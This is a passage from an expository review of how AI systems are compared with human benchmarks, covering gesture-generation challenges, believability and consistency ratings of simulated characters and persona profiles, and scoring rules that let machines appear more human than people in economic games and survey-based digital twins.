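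The lead in human-likeness is weaker evidence than it seems. In *The GENEA Challenge 2023*, Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues (2023) point out that motion capture has flaws and doesn't always look completely human. The character also had no mouth movements or gaze. The human benchmark was therefore an imperfect recording of human movement, and a system could outscore it by producing smoother motion without moving more like a person than the performer did.

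The gap in speech fit is more informative, because viewers of silent clips couldn't judge whether the gestures matched the speech. People gesture in time with their words and often use their hands to illustrate what they mean. If the claim is that the character gestures like a person, a test without sound is a clear case of construct underrepresentation, because it leaves this out.

### The mismatching method

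One remedy is to play the sound and ask viewers how well the gestures fit the speech, as the 2020 challenge did. *A large, crowdsourced evaluation of gesture generation systems on common data* (2021) describes a control condition in which the organisers paired motion capture of real people with unrelated speech. Viewers rated these mismatched movements as more appropriate to the speech than those of any synthetic system, according to Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024) in *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard*. They seem to have rated the movements as appropriate because they looked natural.

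Viewers in 2020 were told to ignore human-likeness when they rated how well the gestures fit the speech. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later analysis still found a correlation of over 0.5 between clips' average scores for human-likeness and for speech fit. Ratings of different qualities should be able to differ (psychologists call this discriminant evidence), but asking a different question wasn't enough to separate these two.

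The later challenges solved most of the problem with a method called mismatching. The organisers make two videos with the same speech, one with the movements a system generated for that speech and one with movements the same system generated for different speech. Viewers choose the video in which the movements fit the speech better. Because both sets of movements come from the same system, their general quality is about the same. A system that ignores the speech will score about 50%, however natural its movements look.

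On this test, viewers in 2022 preferred the matched video about 75% of the time for real people and at most 60.5% of the time for any system. The 2023 challenge, which tested twelve new systems and two older ones, gave similar results, with 73.6% for people and 61.8% for the best system. If viewers guessed whenever they didn't notice the connection, they noticed it in about 47% of trials for people and 24% for the best system.

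The 2023 ratings also show that human-likeness can be a poor guide to speech fit. The system with the second-highest human-likeness had a median of 65, close to the 71 for motion capture, but its speech fit was only 55.8%. One of the older systems had a median human-likeness of just 43 and about the same speech fit, 56.6%. Someone comparing the two in silent clips would have seen a large difference and expected a similar one in speech fit.

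A system can rate highly for both human-likeness and speech fit and still produce movements that don't suit what the other person in the conversation is doing. Kucherenko and colleagues also tested for this, using clips in which the character was listening. The best system scored 53.5%. The system that had come first on both other ratings scored 46.7%, slightly worse than chance.

### The latest gesture benchmark

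Few developers outside the challenges adopted mismatching. Nagy and colleagues reviewed 26 papers from leading graphics and computer-vision conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found that none used it or controlled for motion quality in any other way. They concluded that claims of near-human fit between gestures and speech in this literature were unreliable, and retested six recent systems with more than 600 viewers.

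In the earlier version of the method, the two videos showed different movements, so one might still look better by chance. Their new version shows the same movements in both videos, with different speech in the same voice. Each piece of speech appears equally often as the right and the wrong match, so a preference for a particular sentence can't affect the result.

For realism, viewers compared silent clips in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

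A's expected win rate against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Motion capture had a rating of 1133 and the best system, ConvoFusion, had 1102, giving it an expected win rate of about 46% against real movements. A related system, RAG-Gesture, came next with 1088. On speech fit, however, both systems scored about 50%, so viewers thought their movements suited the right speech no better than random speech. In an earlier study by RAG-Gesture's developers, viewers judging how well gestures fitted the speech preferred the system's gestures to people's 44.6% of the time. Those viewers were probably responding mostly to how good the movements looked.

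By contrast, DiffuseStyleGesture's realism rating of 701 implies that it would win only about 8% of comparisons with motion capture, but its speech fit of 60% was level with the best of the six systems. A developer who chose by realism alone would have rejected one of the two systems that responded most to the speech.

An automatic measure that compares the rhythm of the movements with the rhythm of the speech also failed to detect the problem. RAG-Gesture and people scored almost the same (0.648 and 0.645), although viewers rated RAG-Gesture lowest for how well its movements fit the speech.

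These results are already out of date in one important respect. In a 2026 supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, the researchers added a system called Seamless, whose developers had trained it on a different and newer collection of recorded conversations. It nearly matched motion capture on realism and was level with it on speech fit:

| Test | Human-likeness, people | Human-likeness, best system | Speech fit, people | Speech fit, best system |
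|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENEA 2022, whole body | 70 | 71 | About 75% | At most 60.5% |
| GENEA 2022, upper body | 63 | 69 | About 75% | At most 60.5% |
| GENEA 2023 | 71 | 69 | 73.6% | 61.8% |
| 2025 benchmark | 1133 (Elo) | 1102 (Elo) | 74% | 60% |
| 2026 supplement | 1118 (Elo) | 1112 (Elo) | 74% | 75% |

Seamless leads the other systems on both human-likeness and speech fit, although the best system on one measure is not always the best on the other. Its speech-fit score of 75% is too close to the human score of 74% to be called higher, since the margin of error is about four percentage points. Earlier systems' gestures fit speech poorly, but this result shows that synthetic gestures don't have to.

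People score only 74% because many gestures just mark the rhythm of speech and can suit more than one sentence. Mismatching measures how specific a gesture is to the words, which is not quite the same as how appropriate it is. Nagy and colleagues imagine a system whose movements would suit any speech. It would score 50%, the same as a system whose movements suited none.

In the original benchmark, viewers gave rhythm and timing as the reason for their choice more often than meaning or emotion, so a system could do well mainly by moving at the right moments. The clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds and showed a single character with a masked face and no visible feet. The benchmark doesn't test whether Seamless would also respond to another person in a conversation, an ability the 2023 challenge tested.

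## Ratings of simulated characters and personas

The gesture researchers could compare each system with recordings of a real performer. Researchers who simulate whole characters often have no real person to compare with, because the character is made up. They usually give a language model a persona profile, a written description of an invented user or character, and have it speak and act as that person would.

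A high rating for a simulated character could support three claims, which need different evidence. Suppose a model plays Ruth, a retired nurse who distrusts surgeons. She is believable if judges can easily imagine meeting her, so their impressions are enough to establish this. She is consistent if she never contradicts her profile by, say, mentioning tomorrow's shift at the hospital or praising a surgeon, and anyone with the profile can check this. She resembles real retired nurses if she votes, worries and changes her mind much as they do. Showing this resemblance requires data on retired nurses, because a novelist could write a believable and perfectly consistent nurse who is unlike almost all of them.

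### The Smallville interviews

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a small virtual town called Smallville with 25 characters, all run by ChatGPT. Their system kept a log of what each character saw and did, and looked up relevant entries whenever the character had to act or speak. It also used the log to draw broader conclusions, called reflections, and to plan.

After two days of game time, the researchers interviewed the characters about such things as their weekly routines, who was running for mayor, and what they would do if breakfast was burning. Three reduced versions of the system answered the same questions, one without reflections, one without reflections or plans, and one without any of the log. Crowdworkers answered them too, each playing one character. One hundred judges then each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked the five sets of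 answers from most to least believable.

Park and colleagues converted these rankings into TrueSkill ratings. TrueSkill, which Xbox Live has used to rank players, extends the Elo system to contests with more than two competitors. It estimates each competitor's skill, with an uncertainty that shrinks as results come in. Two competitors with equal ratings should each win about half their contests against each other. The last column below is calculated assuming TrueSkill's standard settings.

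| Who answered | TrueSkill rating | How often the full system should rank higher |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | – |
| System without reflections | 26.88 | 69% |
| System without reflections or plans | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| System without any of the log | 21.21 | 93% |

The paper puts the full system's lead over the weakest version at about eight standard deviations. This is misleading because the standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, not the spread of the judges' opinions. With more judges it would shrink, and the lead would look bigger even if opinions stayed the same. The 93% in the table gives a better idea of the gap, which is still large.

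The 88% against crowdworkers is also higher than the 73% that GPT-4.5 achieved against real people in Jones and Bergen's experiment, but the two figures measure different things. The Smallville judges ranked answers by believability, while the judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment had to pick out the human.

### How good were the crowdworkers?

Each crowdworker watched a replay of one character's two days, looked through the log and wrote answers in that character's voice. The system had an advantage because it could search the log automatically for entries relevant to each question, while a worker had to find or remember them. One researcher read one answer from each worker, all to the same question, to check that it was coherent and in character, and had other workers redo four of the 25 sets of answers.

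The missing search function can't fully explain the workers' low rating. The weakest version of the system was ChatGPT with no access to the log of a character's life, yet the difference between its rating and that of the workers, who had just watched that life, was not statistically significant. Perhaps the workers made little use of what they had seen, or judges cared more about how well an answer was written than about what it contained. Having an editor polish the workers' answers without adding information would help distinguish between these explanations.

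Park and colleagues used this benchmark to check whether the system met "a basic level of behavioral competency", and warned that the crowdworkers did not represent the best that people could do. The study therefore does not prove that AI characters are more believable than human ones. A fair test of that claim would need professional writers or actors.

The crowdworkers also differed from Jones and Bergen's human foils, who spoke for themselves. They spoke for fictional characters, so the study was more like a writing contest than a comparison between a machine and a person. A win for the machine therefore doesn't raise the question of how anything could be more human than a human. It also can't show that the characters resemble real people, because they weren't based on any. A later study led by Park could compare its agents with the 1,052 real people they were based on.

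Some of the characters behaved oddly over the two days. Mei often greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him it had been good to talk, "as always". Isabella, who was planning a Valentine's Day party, rarely refused a suggestion, even one for a professional networking event, and gradually took on other people's interests. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests helpfully. They found these problems by studying the whole simulation. The judges ranked interview answers for one character at a time, so they had little chance of noticing that the whole town was unusually agreeable.

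### When believability is the right target

For games and fiction, believability is often exactly what a designer needs. Park and colleagues trace the idea to work on game characters and compare it to the illusion of life in Disney films. A player who meets an innkeeper in a fantasy game wants to be drawn into the story, whether or not the character behaves like a real innkeeper. The judges in such an evaluation stand in for the audience, so their reactions are the outcome the designer cares about rather than a proxy for it.

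An above-human score also makes sense here, because ordinary conversation is often dull and hard to follow, and writers have always created characters more vivid than most real people. If a model writes better answers for a character than a crowdworker does, the game will probably be better.

Even so, the test should match how people will meet the character. Five interview answers may be enough to judge a character who appears in one scene, but not a companion who follows the player for forty hours. Players also meet many characters in the same game. A town where nobody ever says no soon stops being believable, even if each polite character is believable alone. Variation between characters therefore matters in games too, even if it needn't match the variation in any real population.

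The case for believability is much weaker for some other uses that Park and colleagues mention, such as rehearsing difficult conversations and testing theories about society. Someone who practises asking for a pay rise with a character like Isabella will find it much too easy, however believable she seems. Park and colleagues say their agents should never replace real human input in studies and design, and suggest using them for early prototypes or for tests that would be too risky with real participants.

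### Persona profiles by experts and by GPT-4o

Software designers use persona profiles to remind themselves who their users are. The profiles should resemble real users, since a team that designs for an imaginary customer may build the wrong product. *The Impostor is Among Us* (Lazik, Katins and colleagues, 2025) compared ten profiles written by people who worked in human-computer interaction with ten written by GPT-4o. Fifty-four people who were not professional designers rated all twenty on seven-point scales, knowing that the set included both kinds.

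| Quality | Which profiles scored higher | Effect size (r) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | GPT-4o | 0.60 | < 0.001 |
| Informativeness for design | GPT-4o | 0.60 | < 0.001 |
| Positivity | GPT-4o | 0.59 | < 0.001 |
| Clarity | GPT-4o | 0.56 | < 0.001 |
| Stereotypicality | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Likability | No significant difference | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Relatability | No significant difference | 0.03 | 0.85 |
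| Believability | No significant difference | 0.01 | 0.96 |

By convention, an r of 0.3 counts as a medium effect and 0.5 as a large one. Here r measures how consistently participants favoured one set over the other, not how many points apart the two sets' ratings were.

The two sets were equally believable, but participants could tell them apart to some extent. They agreed more strongly that a profile was "human-crafted" when a person had written it, and that it was "AI-generated" when GPT-4o had, with an r of about 0.41 in each case. This is good evidence that participants leaned toward the right answer, but it doesn't show what share of profiles a typical participant identified correctly.

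Participants' comments suggest that many correctly took relentless cheerfulness as a sign of AI. Another clue was a lack of interests outside work, as with GPT-4o's Jane Doe, a digital marketer who tries out new marketing strategies in her spare time. One of the experts invented Henriette Bauer, a retired secretary who has left the smartphone her daughter gave her in a drawer for three years. Several participants mistakenly treated consistency as a sign of a human author, although participants as a group rated GPT-4o's profiles as more consistent. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of mistake with well-proportioned faces.

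The two sets differ most in how varied their characters are. GPT-4o's characters were all aged between 27 and 50, alternated between men and women, and had office jobs in technology, business or management. The experts' characters were aged between 10 and 72 and included a firefighter, a gardener and a schoolchild. A team that relied on GPT-4o's set would have no children, pensioners or manual workers in mind, even though each profile might seem reasonable on its own. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a general tendency for language models to act as an "average persona" and produce typical behaviour with too little variation.

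But the experts' profiles were invented too. Seven of their ten characters were men, and the average age was 51. Five of the ten experts had never made a persona before, and none had interviewed users for this one. The ratings therefore can't establish which set of profiles is closer to the users of any actual product.

Lazik and colleagues compare their results with two earlier studies. In one, Salminen and colleagues found that people rated AI-generated profiles as believable, consistent and informative, and did not find them stereotypical. That study included no human-written profiles, which may explain the disagreement about stereotypes, since raters had nothing less stereotypical to compare the AI-generated profiles with.

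Schuller and colleagues compared the two kinds of profile and found no significant difference, but they had only 11 participants. A study that small would usually miss even an effect as large as the one Lazik and colleagues found (r = 0.41), because the test statistic would be about 1.4 and significance at the usual level requires 1.96. The earlier result is therefore no reason to think that people can't tell the difference.

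### Rewarding more consistency than people show

Other researchers measure persona fidelity, how closely a model keeps to the character it was given, rather than believability. They usually treat a higher score as better. That is reasonable for a customer-service character with a fixed script, but real people contradict themselves, have moods and act out of character. A benchmark for simulations of people therefore also needs a measure of how consistent people are.

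Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, had models write interview answers, essays and social media posts with an assigned personality, such as "introverted" or "neither extroverted nor introverted". GPT-4o then scored each sentence from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait. One measure is the share of sentences that match the assigned level. Another, for internal consistency, works out on this scale as:

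internal consistency = 1 − (standard deviation of the sentence scores) / 2

A text in which every sentence scores 3 gets a perfect 1, and one split evenly between 1s and 5s gets 0.

The paper illustrates this with two diary entries by someone who is neither extroverted nor introverted. In the first, the writer has coffee, does some work, talks to a few people and finds nothing special about the day. This entry gets full marks. In the second, the writer enjoys coffee with friends but finds it draining, loves brainstorming, suddenly wants to be alone, and later goes out again but wonders whether that was a mistake. This entry scores 0 for matching the persona and 0.06 for internal consistency. Shin and colleagues treat it as a failure to stay in character, but many people fall between the two extremes because they like company on some occasions and solitude on others.

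The same problem affects the main results. When Shin and colleagues told GPT-4o to write essays as someone neither emotionally stable nor neurotic, the sentences averaged 3.41, close to the middle of the scale, but only 9% were at the middle level. Most sentences presumably expressed either calm or worry, as sentences about feelings tend to. Some of the low scores are fair, though. Essays by a character meant to be neither open-minded nor close-minded averaged 4.58, so GPT-4o did make that character too open-minded.

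Six people checked GPT-4o's scoring by comparing pairs of sentences, and their judgements agreed well with it. But Shin and colleagues scored no texts by real people, so nobody knows how writing by someone with a middling personality would score. Such a person's diary might well look more like the entry that failed.

Variation between conversations is also hard to interpret without a human benchmark. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores, and counts this as strong stability. That may be right if every conversation is supposed to involve the same person, but if each stands for a different person who fits the description, the low figure could mean that the simulated people are too alike.

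*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), in which models played students with different levels of ADHD symptoms, found that moderate profiles were the least stable. It raises the possibility that simulations are least reliable for the borderline cases that are most common in real populations. Part of the pattern may come from the scale. In *Stable Personas*, low-intensity characters rated themselves at less than 2 points on average, which left little room for their ratings to fall. Moderate characters' ratings were far from either end of the scale.

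### A consistency test that people also took

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, scored people as well as simulated characters. They adapted their method from interrogators, who expose false identities by asking follow-up questions, checking facts and asking the same thing twice. An automated interviewer asked 50 questions to each of 63 people and to ten characters from each of eight simulation systems, then repeated the opening questions about age, work and family. Another model checked the answers for contradictions.

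People avoided contradicting themselves in 94% of their answers, so about three answers in a typical interview conflicted with something they had said earlier. Five of the eight systems scored higher, at 96% to 98%. Without the human participants for comparison, 98% would have looked like a better result than 94%, even though it is less human-like.

Some systems avoided contradictions partly by saying very little. Characters from one of them, Twin 2K 500, gave a substantive answer only 38% of the time, compared with 86% for people. Kim and colleagues therefore combined consistency and the rate of substantive answers into a single score that is low if either is low. People ranked first on this score.

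Evasion doesn't fully explain the systems' lower contradiction rates. Even if all the contradictions came from substantive answers, four of the five systems would have contradicted themselves in only about 3% to 5% of those answers, compared with about 7% for people. These four systems were less forthcoming than people and more consistent when they answered. A simulation meant to resemble people should match them on both measures rather than score as close as possible to 100%.

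When questions were repeated, people also lost marks for replies such as "I already answered that", which the scoring model rated as inconsistent. Most people would find that reply natural. A character that gives its date of birth again each time scores higher, even though it is behaving less like a person.

Kim and colleagues left personality out of their test because real people often combine traits that seem to conflict, such as being extroverted and preferring to stay at home. Shin and colleagues marked down the second diary entry for almost exactly this behaviour. Kim and colleagues also excluded characters from novels and films, arguing that they reflect an author's intentions rather than real behaviour.

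One of the eight systems came from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who had trained a model for consistency. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, they rewarded the model for keeping to its persona, as judged by another language model. They justified using a model as the judge on the grounds that it agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with one another. The human raters' agreement was only 0.063 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low when raters give nearly everything the same label, but it is still unclear whether people share a definite idea of consistency for the model to learn.

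In Kim and colleagues' test, the system avoided contradictions 96% of the time but gave a substantive answer to only 20% of questions, and many of its replies were unrelated to the interviewer's questions. Rewarding consistency may have encouraged this evasiveness, but another specially trained system was even more evasive, so the reward may not be the cause.

### Language models as judges of personas

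Because human ratings are slow and expensive, many developers have a language model judge instead. *PsyMem* (2025), for example, measures the human-likeness of role-playing models by asking GPT-4o whether a person produced the dialogue. Language models are doubtful judges of whether dialogue is human. When Rathi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge transcripts, the models labeled the best version of GPT-4 human more often than they labeled real people human.

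A judge of role-play should at least be able to recognise who is speaking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dialogue from novels, screenplays and educational videos. The best model picked the right speaker 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for human volunteers.

People and models answered different questions, so the gap of 22 percentage points is not a fair estimate of the difference between them. Zhou and colleagues first removed items that were easy for one model, then gave people only items that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently got wrong. They call this choice conservative because people might have done even better on the full set. The result does show that people can easily answer many questions that a model gets wrong, but questions chosen because a model got them wrong need not be hard for people.

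In one example, Harry Potter complains that Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies that he is getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy. The speaker is Ron, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance and Ron 10%, because the measured tone didn't fit Ron's usual way of reacting. The model relied on what was typical of each character and overlooked the context. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) likewise cites evidence that models often miss characters acting against their stated traits. A model that judges this way will tend to rate a caricature above a character who sometimes acts unexpectedly.

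Newer models are much better at spotting obvious mismatches. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to score replies against a personality description. When the wrong description was the opposite of the right one, GPT-5.4 gave the correct match the higher score in 97% of cases. In a harder test, where the correct match had to beat two alternatives involving other traits, it succeeded in only 45% of cases, compared with about 33% for guessing.

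Li and colleagues also developed a method in which a model separately judges a reply's goal, its attitude to the other person and its style. With the open model Qwen2.5, this method raised success on the harder test to 68%. Part of the improvement over GPT-5.4 came from how ties were counted. GPT-5.4 gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, which often produce ties, and a tie counted as a failure. When ties received half credit, the new method scored 81% and GPT-5.4 scored 79%.

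The harder test also counts some reasonable judgements as mistakes. It might treat a reply written for a very outgoing person as a wrong match for a very agreeable one, although many people are both. Li and colleagues checked their items with human annotators, but a judge who accepts such a reply may know that these personality traits can occur together.

Judges can also reward characters for displaying their persona. *Persona-Pruner* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to make smaller role-playing models for uses such as game characters, gives the example of a 44-year-old financial analyst. A model judge gave the character 86 for explaining how the stock market works, but only 38 for a story about a lost bird. This is only one example, but a real analyst telling a child a story about a bird wouldn't necessarily sound like an analyst.

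High agreement between model judges and people can be weak evidence that the models judge well when most of the human scores are similar. In *MatrAIx* (2026), six people rated 100 persona profiles on five measures. Their scores averaged 4.1 out of 5, and 85% were 4 or 5. Claude's scores were within one point of the human average 94% of the time, and GPT's 79% of the time. A judge who gave every profile a 4 without reading it would probably have agreed with people more often than GPT did.

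## Comparisons with records of human behaviour

Instead of using judges, researchers can compare a system's behaviour with records of what people did. Judges' mistaken ideas about people and machines then no longer affect the result, but the comparison still needs a scoring rule, and under some rules a machine can also score higher than real people.

### Typical choices in economic games

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. About 88,600 of them, mostly students, had played economic games on a teaching platform, and the rest had taken a personality test. Each chatbot played each of eight roles 30 times. Two of these roles were the proposer and the responder in the ultimatum game, in which the proposer offers the responder part of $100 and neither gets anything if the responder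 refuses.

To score a role, a computer drew one choice made by the chatbot and one made by a person. The choice that was more common among people counted as more human, and equally common choices tied. This method is equivalent to a judge who rewards typicality and knows exactly how people behave.

| Who played against a randomly drawn person | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person, average of all roles | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |
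| GPT-3.5, average of all roles | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4, average of all roles | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4 as ultimatum proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |

If each tie counts as half a win, GPT-4's win rate is 57% and GPT-3.5's is 42%. GPT-4 did best where it repeated a popular choice. As proposer in the ultimatum game, it offered exactly half every time. About a third of people also offered half, and no other offer was as common, so GPT-4 could not lose and its win rate was 83%. A judge who also knew that GPT-4 always offers half would attribute any other offer to the person, and GPT-4's win rate would drop to 17%.

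Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a machine which always makes the most common human choice will always win or tie under their rule, but would lose if the judge knew it did this. They kept the rule because Turing's interrogator would not have this knowledge. The rule is reasonable for modelling Turing's game but poor for finding out whether a chatbot behaves as people do, because the researchers had already recorded the chatbot's choices and had no need to ignore them.

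The rule also misleads when GPT-4 loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate, GPT-4 cooperated in 92% of first rounds and people in 45%. A machine that never cooperated would have lost no comparisons, even though its cooperation rate would have been almost as far from people's as GPT-4's was.

On the personality test, GPT-4's median scores fell between the 32nd and 63rd percentiles for all five traits. Each score is unremarkable, but if the traits were independent, only about one person in 185 would be as close to the middle on all five.

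Mei and colleagues point out that the variation among people came mostly from different individuals who each chose once, whereas the variation in GPT-4's choices came from asking the same chatbot repeatedly. One person asked 30 times might also offer half every time. GPT-4 could therefore resemble one person despite its narrow range, but the narrowness matters a great deal if the chatbot has to stand in for many people. In its account of the study, the University of Michigan lists product design, policymaking and education as areas where the narrowness is a limitation.

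Later models did even better under the same rule without matching the range of human choices. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, collected 50 responses per game from each of 17 models. Llama 3.1 405B won 46.4% of comparisons and lost 24.1%, a win rate of 61% with ties split. The researchers also measured how far choices would have to move, on average, to turn each model's distribution into the human one. Llama's distance was 22.3, slightly worse than the 20.5 for Mistral Large 2, which won less often. The model closest to people was a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, because its choices were relatively varied, though someone choosing by win rate would probably have rejected it.

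Both studies compare a chatbot with people in general. *BehaviorBench*, a benchmark from June 2026 that uses records from the same teaching platform, also includes tasks about individuals. In one task, a model is given a player's first moves in several games and must predict that player's first move in another game.

### Agents built from 1,052 interviews

Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville study of believable characters, later tested whether a model can imitate particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for money.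 Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers gave a language model some of this information about each participant and asked it to reproduce that participant's survey answers. The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and a 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that were also in the interview, which left 150.

| Source of the predicted answers | Exact matches | Divided by people's own consistency |
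|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Claude, given age, sex, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The interviews contain useful information about individuals. Claude did about nine percentage points better with an interview than with basic demographic facts, and kept most of that advantage when the researchers deleted 80% of the transcript at random.

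The last column makes the agents look closer to people than they are, because anyone can score 0.75 by giving the most common answer, without knowing anything about the person. Measured from 0.75, agents given only the interview close half of the gap to people's own consistency, and agents given the interview and survey answers close two-thirds.

For the economic games, the extra information didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, all types of agent missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as guessing the average choice for everyone (0.28). People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. A life story may show what somebody values without showing what they will do with real money. The agents also stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that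 models imitating particular people made decisions more like the rational agent of economic theory than like people.

### Dividing by a person's own consistency

The ratio in the last column comes from a sensible idea. People don't always repeat their answers, so it seems unfair to expect an agent to match them every time. Park and colleagues therefore registered this measure in advance:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves two weeks later

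They take a score of 1 to mean that the agent predicts someone's answers as accurately as that person repeats them. An agent can score above 1 by being more predictable than the person.

Suppose someone answers a yes/no question with "yes" 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Two answers agree if both are "yes" (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are "no" (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the person agrees with themselves 68% of the time. An agent that always answers "yes" agrees with the person 80% of the time. Its score is its agreement with the person divided by the person's agreement with themselves, 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. An agent that behaved exactly like the person would agree with them 68% of the time and score only 1.

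| How often the person gives their usual answer | Agreement with themselves | Agreement with an agent that always gives it | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 1.15 |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 1.21 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 1.18 |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 1.10 |

A machine can therefore score above human even when no judge is involved. Variation in a person's answers affects both sides of a retest but only one side of a comparison with this agent, so it lowers the person's score more than the agent's.

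The example assumes that people partly make up their answers on the spot. Zaller and Feldman's theory of survey responses, which *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises, supports this by proposing that people average whichever considerations come to mind at that moment. But many survey questions concern settled facts or firm opinions, and people may remember their earlier answers, so the effect on a whole survey should be smaller than in the table. None of the agents scored above 1 on the General Social Survey.

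On personality, however, the best agents predicted people's answers less accurately than people repeated them, even though the agents scored exactly 1.00, which should mean equal accuracy. Their average error was 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for people retaking the test. The agents' trait profiles had an average correlation of 0.86 with people's, and people's two profiles had an average correlation of 0.95 with each other, so dividing the averages gives 0.91. The supplement's figure of 1.00 probably comes from dividing separately for each person before averaging, which gives a lot of weight to inconsistent people. For example, if an agent has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two people whose own retest correlations are 1 and 0.5, its average ratio is 1.2.

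The revised study reports raw accuracy alongside people's own consistency in the main text and puts the ratios in a supplement. It also reports a standard correction for correlations, which divides by the square root of the product of the person's and the agent's reliabilities. This accounts for inconsistency in both sets of answers and gives a correlation of 0.88 for personality. The older ratio is still cited. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) says the interview agents reached 85% of participants' own consistency on the General Social Survey, but doesn't include the score for always giving the most common answers.

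That omission can reverse a conclusion. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examined Twin-2K-500, a collection of answers from more than 2,000 people that researchers use to build "digital twins". A language model given information about each person reached an accuracy of 72.65, or 89.0% of people's retest accuracy of 81.63. Predicting the average answer to each question for everybody reached 75.56, or 92.6%. The scoring gave partial credit for numerical answers that were close, so an average answer was a safe choice. On its own, the 89.0% result would suggest that the model imitated individuals well, but the model was less accurate than a method that ignored the differences between them.

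### Text that classifiers can still detect

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare with records, but written text needs another method. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used a classifier instead of a human judge to tell human text from machine text. Nine open models wrote replies to posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating particular users. The researchers had 20 real replies for each of 250 X users, 492 Reddit users and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies, so guessing would be right half the time.

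When the models had a written description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. Adding ten of the user's real replies typically lowered its accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts by another 2 to 10. The persona description itself made almost no difference, in contrast with GPT-4.5's success with human judges. Even when the researchers generated 20 replies and kept the one most likely to pass as human, the classifier was usually still right 70–80% of the time.

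High classifier accuracy is strong evidence that two sets of text differ. Total variation distance measures the size of the difference as the share of one distribution that would have to change to turn it into the other. With equal numbers of texts from each set, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + distance)/2, so an accuracy of 85% means a distance of at least 0.70. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that the sets are similar, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

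Whether the difference matters depends on what the text is for. Some of the most useful clues on X were hashtag and emoji counts, which are unlikely to matter to someone studying which arguments people find convincing. Toxicity was also among the main clues on all three platforms, and remained important on X and Reddit after the researchers improved the prompts. A simulation with the wrong level of hostility would be a poor way to study online arguments, even if readers accepted every message as human. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of difference was detected, so it helps to identify the features behind it.

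Pagan and colleagues also describe a trade-off between sounding human and expressing what the real user had said, but their results suggest that the two qualities are nearly unrelated. Prompts that made replies harder to detect lowered their similarity in meaning to the real replies only slightly (from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit, for example). When the researchers picked the best of 20 replies by each standard, the two picks matched 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. A reply that differs in meaning from the real one isn't necessarily unlike a person's either, since a user who replied to the same post twice might make a different point each time.

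Most of these models were small, and all are now old. Newer ones are harder for people to detect, but the differences may remain. In experiments with more than 3,800 human interrogators, Zhao and colleagues found that people had more trouble distinguishing GPT-5's answers from human ones than they did with GPT-4's. But when the models were the interrogators, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at telling human and machine answers apart.

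### Predicting how a group will answer

Another approach asks a model for the whole distribution of a group's answers. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 sets of data on opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other behaviour, with participants from more than 130 countries. They tested 45 models on about 13,500 combinations of a question and a group. The basic score compares a model's prediction with an even split between the options:

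score = 100 × (1 − distance from the human distribution / distance of an even split from the human distribution)

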